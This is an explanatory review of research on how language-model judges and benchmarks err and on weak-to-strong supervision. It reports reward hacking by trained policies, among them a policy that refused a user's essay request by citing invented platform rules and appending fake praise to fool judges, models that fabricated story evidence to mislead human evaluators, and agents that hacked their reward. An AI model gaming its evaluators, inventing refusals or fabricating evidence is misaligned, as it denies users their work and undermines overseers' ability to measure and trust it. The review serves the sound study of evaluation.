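A grader with a strict standard can err in the same direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a language-model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. The grader put accuracy at 62.1%, while the human raters put it at 72.0%. The grader tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than its standard required, and the human raters passed them.

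The next table shows how much the direction of error varies. Gupta and Joshi report the figures in the first three rows, and the legal grader's figures follow from the study's counts.

| Judge | Task | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | School and competition maths (MATH-500) | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | School and competition maths (MATH-500) | 16.2% | 33.6% |
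| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Answers including artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Language-model grader | Legal questions | 15% | 3% |
| Programs written by 19 language models | Agent tasks | 30–79% | 4–21% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction in which a weaker judge's errors shift as the model improves depends on what the judge checks and who built it, and that the type of judge alone does not determine it.

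### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers often fine-tune a small language model to act as a judge, using answers from whatever models exist at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges assess answers from newer models. They divided nine models, released between June 2024 and March 2025, into a weaker group that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems and a stronger, mostly newer group that solved 42% to 50%. They then fine-tuned three base models on the weaker group's answers, each in three ways, to produce nine judges.

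Each judge saw one correct and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. No training method or judge size was consistently more robust.

Retraining the judges on the stronger group's answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The test pairs were the same, so the original judges had lost some accuracy because the new answers were unfamiliar. Eight of the nine retrained judges also did worse on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's, which supports this explanation because weaker models' mistakes should be easier to spot.

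Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. If a developer uses a fine-tuned judge on new prompts while the policy is also changing, the judge could lose accuracy from both changes.

These results don't show whether a judge that picks the wrong answer from a pair undervalued the correct answer or overvalued the mistake. They also don't show whether judges prefer older models, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. If the lost accuracy only makes a judge's choices more random, a drop from 70% to 65% would shrink a better policy's lead by a quarter without reversing it.

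The choice of reference model also matters, because many pairwise judges compare every system with the same one. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges rank systems well only within a certain range of capability, even when their overall agreement with people looks high. It also found that language-model judges agreed poorly with people when the systems were close in capability. Neighbouring checkpoints of one policy are usually close in capability, and a policy that improves a lot may leave the range in which the reference model is useful.

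Another remedy is to continue training an existing judge on newer answers instead of retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues did this with three of the older judges. The judges' drop in accuracy from the older models' answers to the newer models' answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

### Cases where evaluators missed good work

Several audits in 2026 found that established benchmarks were rejecting correct answers. The causes differed, and in most cases a more capable judge would not have helped.

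The clearest case of a judge that was not capable enough comes from Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Its own language-model judge, Omni-Judge, decides whether a model's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) corrected or set aside faulty problems, then had both Omni-Judge and the more capable GPT-5 mini mark five leading models. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers.

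Two mathematicians checked 100 of those disagreements. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the problem and its reference answer were sound, usually because it had misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case the reference answer was a sum, and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal, but proving it takes some work. Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong, partly because it contained a rounding function that the reference lacked. It also rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

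Omni-Judge's errors affected some models much more than others. GPT-5's overall score was almost the same whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini was the judge, so Omni-Judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have roughly cancelled out. But on the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores for the five models ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to about 4 points above. Gemini 3 Pro rose to first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. This is close to an example of a weak judge scoring a better model lower, but the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead depends on GPT-5 mini having judged Gemini's answers correctly too.

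A better judge isn't always enough, because the reference answer can be wrong or incomplete, as it was in 11 of the 100 disagreements in the same audit. One problem was to find every pair of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers other pairs, such as 9 and 2, and the mathematicians confirmed that its answer was right. GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat the reference as correct, so it marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct.

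Overly narrow tests caused most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A solution passes if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

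The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that fixed the bug without creating a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

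These tests also rewarded memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, including the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required. A model that had seen the original fix in training could pass where an equally good solution from another model would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

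The high error rates in such audits can overstate how much of a benchmark is faulty. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model often failed. About 82 of those tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark if all the tasks it did not review were sound.

More generally, a judge's mistakes make up a growing share of a model's recorded failures as the model improves, even if the judge stays the same. The share of rejected outputs that are actually good is

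(1 − t)q / [(1 − t)q + (1 − f)(1 − q)]

where q is the share of all outputs that are good. Take a checker that accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If the model is right 40% of the time, about 9% of its rejected answers are correct. If it is right 80% of the time, the figure is 36%, and at 95% it is 73%. The score still rises at each step, from 34% to 69% to 82%. An auditor who finds that most of a strong model's failures are really the judge's mistakes has good reason to distrust the benchmark's remaining headroom, but has not shown that the judge turned a gain into a fall.

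Faulty problems and answers can survive careful checking by experts. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's several hundred unpublished problems, some of which would take a researcher days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A corrected version released in June dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

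Epoch AI's totals combine wrong answers in the key with flaws in the questions. Either can make a model lose marks for correct mathematics, and a stronger judge using the same key would make the same mistake. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, as expected if the errors affected every model alike.

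## What caused the score gap in runs where the truth was known?

In most published experiments with a score gap, reward hacking caused at least part of it. The policy usually improved at first, then kept earning more reward for work that a better judge rejected. In one experiment the judges also disagreed because they applied different standards, and in another a faulty answer checker made a policy's accuracy seem to collapse when it had not fallen. Only some of these experiments had an answer key. The others treated a more capable model's verdict as the truth, and that verdict can be wrong.

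### Checklists for medical and science answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted checklist of things a good answer should include, such as a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. The training judge marked each item as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. In each subject, they trained the policy once against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Their panel of three leading models marked the same answers against the same checklists, but its marks did not affect the reward.

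Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on the policy's answers. The weaker judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

| Judge | Medicine: undeserved credit | Medicine: credit withheld | Science: undeserved credit | Science: credit withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
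| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts. The untrained policy missed most items, so the judges had more chances to wrongly accept an item than to wrongly reject one. If the panel credited about 29% of the medical items, roughly as it did for the same policy in another check, then GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% of the unmet items and wrongly rejected about 23% of the met ones. A similar calculation for science gives about 28% wrongly accepted and 15% wrongly rejected. GPT-4o-mini was therefore not especially lenient towards medical answers before training.

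To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers measured the exploitation rate every 25 steps. This is the share of items newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise against the weak judge in medicine, so the effect was not limited to a small policy.

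The policy also made real progress by the panel's standard. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, the policy's score similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 31.6% by step 450. Each setting had only one training run, so the small slip could be partly chance. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is better evidence of hacking because it appeared in both subjects.

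The policy exploited fairly simple grading mistakes. A language model sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of an item, such as giving one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A careful reader can check most of these cases against the text, so the panel did not need to be better at medicine than the policy to catch them.

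The panel's members were far from perfect judges, scoring between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts (macro-F1). GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores come from older models' answers. They suggest that a modest difference between two judges on fixed answers can become a large one once a policy trains against the weaker judge.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer policy and a different held-out judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on scores from GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On a harder subset of HealthBench, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's later reached 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell from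 a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these curves do not rule out a held-out judge whose errors change with the policy. We can use the size of the fall to estimate how much those errors would have had to change. For the science answers to have been as good at step 600 as at the peak, Claude would have had to start rejecting almost a third of the items it used to credit, assuming it never gave undeserved credit. In medicine, where the score it gave fell by about 3 points, rejecting a tenth would have been enough.

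The answers are stronger evidence than either curve. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini was accepting 41.5% of the medical items when Claude rejected them, while the reverse was true of only 2.5%. The same judge's errors were much more balanced in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison before training. The two comparisons used different policies, questions and reference judges, but the change is what one would expect if training steers a policy towards answers its judge wrongly accepts.

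Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30% to 50% of each checklist from the reward at every step, so that no single item was reliably rewarded. This raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training by 1 to 2 points in medicine and 6 to 7 points in science. The training reward stayed within about two points of the original run's, so it barely indicated which policy was better.

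### The same judges with two standards

In Mahmoud and colleagues' own panel, the same three models judged differently with and without checklists. In the medical run with the strong training judge, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the checklists and the original on 78.4% without them.

About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including specified facts, disclaimers and stylistic features, while under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On the panel's seven-point scales, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8.

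A developer who values thorough answers might accept the extra length, but few would accept more false medical claims. The judges without checklists also applied a standard of their own, since their instructions were to pay particular attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A developer can learn more about such a run from separate ratings for completeness, correctness and length than from either overall preference.

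This also limits HealthBench's value as a check, because it uses checklists too, and about three quarters of their weight rewards including things. The policy trained against the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, but on the same questions the judges without checklists rated it slightly lower overall than the original (4.4 against 4.6). Agreement between two held-out scores is weaker evidence of real improvement when both reward the same kind of answer.

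### School maths with an answer key

Wang used an answer key, which removes the need to trust a panel of judges, to study what makes a judge easy to hack. One possible cause is the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. In their work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues had found that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Another possible cause is the judge's own accuracy, regardless of the policy. These explanations are hard to separate because replacing a judge with a better one changes both its accuracy and the gap.

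Wang therefore trained two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion, making 12 pairings in all. This allowed comparisons between pairings where the judge had a similar lead over the policy but was a different judge. Wang measured a judge's accuracy before training as the probability that it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The judge's lead was the log-odds of that probability minus the log-odds that the policy solved a problem. (A large lead therefore means a relatively strong judge, the reverse of the capability gap defined earlier.)

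Held-out accuracy hardly improved in any pairing of policy and judge. It stayed flat with the best judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and usually fell with weaker ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%.

In the control runs, which used the answer key as the reward, the larger policy improved by about five points, but the smaller one gained only 2.2, which could be chance. Since the same recipe barely taught the smaller policy anything even with the correct answers as the reward, its flat accuracy against the 7-billion-parameter judge is poor evidence of hacking. However, a recipe that teaches little doesn't explain the fall from 33% to 9%.

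In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was hacked sooner. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. The 3-billion-parameter judge's wrong-acceptance rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100% about 3.5 times sooner. If the lead governed hacking, that judge should have taken at least as long to be hacked as the other.

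Across all 12 pairings, more accurate judges were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The data cannot show whether accuracy is the better predictor, because the difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00.

The design explains this, because for any one policy the lead is the judge's accuracy on a different scale minus a constant, so the judges rank in the same order on both measures. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the two measures, and there were just two policies, so adding policies would help more than adding judges. The pairings also share judges, so they are not 12 independent tests.

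The experiment provides even less evidence about judges that a policy has surpassed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family, and results differed a lot between families. Among judges with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, the wrong-acceptance rate moved 37% of the way towards 100% for the Qwen judge, 67% for the Llama judge and 85% for the OLMo judge.

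Wang's first answer checker also produced a false collapse in accuracy. It counted an answer as correct only if the number followed four hash signs, and some policies stopped using that format during training. In two runs with the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 1% and 6% under the strict checker, but it had not fallen under a more lenient checker that also accepted the last number in the answer. A developer who had only the strict scores would have seen a large score gap caused entirely by formatting. Wang found the problem by examining the outputs and rescored the saved answers.

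### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether this method identifies the best judge for training models in creative writing. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, which it did correctly on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

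At every size, the smaller judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which would normally mean winning about two in three head-to-head comparisons. The uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight matched comparisons.

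Further training could also make a judge less useful even as its accuracy on fixed examples rose. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of fixed examples after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The fixed examples were stories written by people, whereas a judge used to train a policy has to score whatever that policy has learned to write, so its accuracy on the policy's writing can fall while its accuracy on the fixed examples rises.

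However, the reference may have favoured the direct judges' policies, because it was also a direct-answer model from the Qwen3 family and may have shared their biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare some of the best outputs, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained against the direct judge opened with the same line. The results are therefore good evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples doesn't reliably predict how well it works in training, but only weak evidence about which policies wrote better stories.

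Larger judges tended to train better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The effect of policy size is more relevant to judges that may become weaker than the policy. When trained against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their best reference score near the end of training, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. This may be because larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

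### When the held-out judge approves too

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies that deceived the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, produced no score gap to investigate. One of them was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against a small reasoning judge. Its held-out score rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply.

The outputs were worthless. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then added a fake end to the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning what the user had asked for. The researchers read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the held-out judge's instructions to target the strategy, but it still worked.

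It also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model compares another's answers with a baseline's, GPT-4.1 was the judge. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. A second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used related tricks and scored 86.2% on those harder prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

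Part of the explanation is that the training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the policies showed the usual gap between high training rewards and low held-out scores. A training judge that closely imitates the held-out judge may share its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can exploit the other. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 supplied none of the judge's training data. A judge's accuracy on fixed examples also did not predict whether its policies would show a gap. The small reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than a larger judge without reasoning did, yet only the larger judge's policies showed a gap.

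Wang found a weaker form of this effect. A Llama judge rarely accepted the wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but it sometimes accepted those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges. A few answers in the second group were actually correct, but the checker had misread them. If this holds more widely, improving the training judge will make hacking rarer but also harder to detect with a second judge.

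People can be fooled as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models using rewards meant to imitate human approval. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while true accuracy barely changed.

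The increase came from wrong answers that looked right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that human evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models supported their answers with invented evidence from the stories and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. If these evaluators had served as the held-out judge, their scores would have risen with the training reward.

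Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the set-up. The policy saw only the first few hundred words of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate at least 86% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which saw none of the story, could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, but their paper had not mentioned it.

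Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return, so the missing text cannot be the only reason for the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. The original acceptance rates still show that hacked answers can mislead people in a hurry, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces such answers.

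### How far the results carry over to weaker held-out judges

Most score gaps in these experiments turned out to involve hacking. A developer can reasonably infer that a new gap probably does too if their held-out judge resembles the ones in the experiments. Most of those judges were much more capable than the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models to check a 7-billion-parameter policy, and Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to check policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Such judges would seldom misunderstand a real improvement and score it as a decline.

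The researchers also chose conditions in which hacking was likely. Mahmoud and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini because it was at the weak end of the range. Wang used small judges that gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and left out the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. These choices make sense for studying hacking, but they mean the proportion of hacked runs in the literature is not an estimate of how often hacking occurs in practice.

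A score gap is better evidence of hacking when the held-out judge is strong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all runs are hacked and the rest are genuine gains. A strong judge produces a gap in 90% of the hacked runs and 5% of the genuine ones, so about 95% of gaps indicate hacking. A weak judge misses more hacks and more gains. If it produces a gap in 50% of the hacked runs and 25% of the genuine ones, only 67% of gaps indicate hacking. Runs without a gap are also more likely to be hacked under the weak judge (40%) than under the strong one (about 10%).

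None of these experiments reports how held-out judges weaker than the policy score a gain that an answer key has confirmed. To measure this, the answer key would have to supply the reward while weaker judges score the policy as it improves, which reverses the usual design. Wang's control runs already recorded a judge's scores while the key supplied the reward. Repeating them with a more capable policy and several weaker judges would provide the missing measurement.

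## What does weak-to-strong supervision say about a model that disagrees with its evaluator?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. Researchers have shown that the capable model often outperforms its supervisor, and that under certain assumptions their disagreement measures the improvement. These results don't justify treating a policy's disagreement with a weaker held-out judge as a sign of progress, because they concern models that learn to copy their supervisor, and a policy never trains on the held-out judge's verdicts. It is more useful to ask how the policy could have gained an ability that the judge lacks.

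### A student that outperforms its teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small language model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task and then had it label new examples. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, which included some mistakes. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct labels to find the best score the student could reach.

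Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, a research group that studied the same method, points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, flaws included, would score 0 on this measure. A student that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

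The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the task closest to a held-out judge's work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

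Burns and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining had already taught the large model most of what it needed, so the labels only had to indicate which task to perform. But a student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% of them wrong. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the student can't learn a rule from them and will probably do better than the teacher on new reviews. But if the teacher labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student can learn to do the same.

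The experiments showed both effects. In many cases, students agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a student agrees with its teacher on 85% of examples and the teacher is right on 70%, the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 15% of examples. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

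More training could make the copying worse. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. This resembles the overoptimisation curve, with the teacher's labels in place of the proxy's score.

### Later results

Weak-to-strong methods have improved a great deal on some tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. A team of AI agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the agents were nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 and, in its headline, that the results vanished in production. Anthropic also reported in its technical post that agents hacked their reward in ways the researchers had not anticipated.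 A high score on one dataset is therefore limited evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the basic method often produces a student worse than its teachers when the data distribution shifts. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can entirely destabilise a student's learning under such a shift. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy's outputs change throughout training.

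Theoretical work has clarified which of a teacher's errors a student can avoid. In a simplified model, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student can always improve on a teacher whose errors come mainly from variance, meaning errors that would change if the teacher were trained on a different sample. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, and others under which the student doesn't improve at all.

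### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that disagreement can measure improvement directly. Their theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, and it measures both error and disagreement as a mean squared difference. The misfit is the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after the student has trained on the teacher's labels. The theorem is

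student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point in space, and the distance between two points is how much the answers differ. The student can reach only some of these points, because fine-tuning in this setting usually adjusts only its last layer. The theorem assumes that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. It also assumes that the correct answers are in the set. Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher's answers, and this point is called the projection.

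Every point on the straight line from the student to the correct answers is reachable. The student is already at the reachable point nearest the teacher, so no step along this line can bring it closer to the teacher. The line must therefore make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from student to teacher, because at any smaller angle a small step towards the correct answers would bring the student closer. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct answers is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. This means the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

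Suppose the correct answer to every question is 10, and the student can only learn to give the same number every time. The teacher's answers alternate between 11 and 15, so the student learns to answer 13. The teacher's mean squared error is 13, the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 9. The student has averaged out the teacher's inconsistency but still overestimates by 3, as the teacher does on average.

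The assumption that the student can reach the correct answers is essential. Suppose the teacher was right and the correct answers do alternate between 11 and 15. The student still answers 13 and the misfit is still 4, but now all of it is the student's error. Charikar and colleagues tested this case by having a more capable model teach a less capable one, and the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. When the less capable model was the teacher, the gain was close to the misfit, both in simulations and in predicting properties of molecules. So evaluators should treat misfit as a gain only if they have reason to think the student is more capable than the teacher at the task.

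### Extending the theorem to classification

Most judges sort outputs into classes, such as correct and incorrect, instead of estimating a number. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classifiers that output probabilities, using cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for such models. The reachable points for a classifier usually don't form a convex set, so the paper has the student blend the predictions of k output layers. This removes the need for convexity but adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

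They still assumed that the student could represent the correct answers. In their experiments on real data it could not, and the misfit was larger than the gain. Misfit and gain matched more closely when the researchers treated the best available student's predictions as the truth. Their result also concerns cross-entropy, which can fall even if the share of correct answers doesn't rise.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both assumptions. Their inequality holds on average over the randomness in training:

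student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + ε

The residual ε is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The inequality guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than ε. With a teacher error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.10 and an ε of 0.15, the student's error could be as high as 0.35. Measuring the disagreement isn't enough to calculate ε, because its formula includes the student's distance from the truth.

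### Disagreement with a judge that did not train the policy

A score gap in reinforcement learning differs from the theorem's misfit in two ways. First, the student in the theorem is trained to match its teacher, and the misfit is whatever it fails to match. A reinforcement learning policy is instead trained to produce outputs that score highly, including any that do so because the judge is wrong. Second, the proof requires the student to be at the reachable point nearest its teacher, and maximising a score need not bring a policy to such a point.

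The theorem also concerns disagreement with the supervisor that trained the model. In a score gap, that supervisor is the training judge, which the policy satisfies more and more. If the theorem did apply, the gain it guaranteed would be small or zero because the policy agrees so closely with the training judge. None of the inequalities include disagreement with a separate, held-out judge.

We can infer little about the policy's accuracy from that disagreement. Suppose a held-out judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing the policy's answers with its own, 70 of which are right. The policy gives the same answers as the judge at the start of training but later differs on 10, so its held-out score drops from 100% to 90%. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the judge's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, as in the example for the theorem. The policy's error can be anywhere from 0.20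 to 0.40.

| What the policy learned | Changed answers now right | Changed answers now wrong | Policy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To correct ten of its mistakes | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| To exploit the training judge, with no net effect on accuracy | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| To exploit the training judge, with a loss of accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0.40 |

In the middle row, the training judge might approve of "yes" whenever a question quotes a statistic. The policy switches ten answers to "yes", and five of them happen to be correct. Its reward rises, but it is no more accurate than before. A developer who sees only the two judges' scores cannot tell this policy from the one that corrected ten mistakes.

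### Where could the gain have come from?

If a policy has surpassed its held-out judge, either it gained information from the training reward that the judge lacks, or training brought out an ability it already had. The first explanation is most plausible when the reward comes from an answer key, a formal proof checker or a stronger model. A small language model that marks answers without the key could easily fail to recognise what the policy has learned.

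Some newer weak-to-strong methods learn from this kind of reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then teaching a stronger model the changes that training made to the small model's behaviour. Copying the small model directly was not enough, because the stronger model would also pick up the small model's limitations. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 48.3% to 58.3%.

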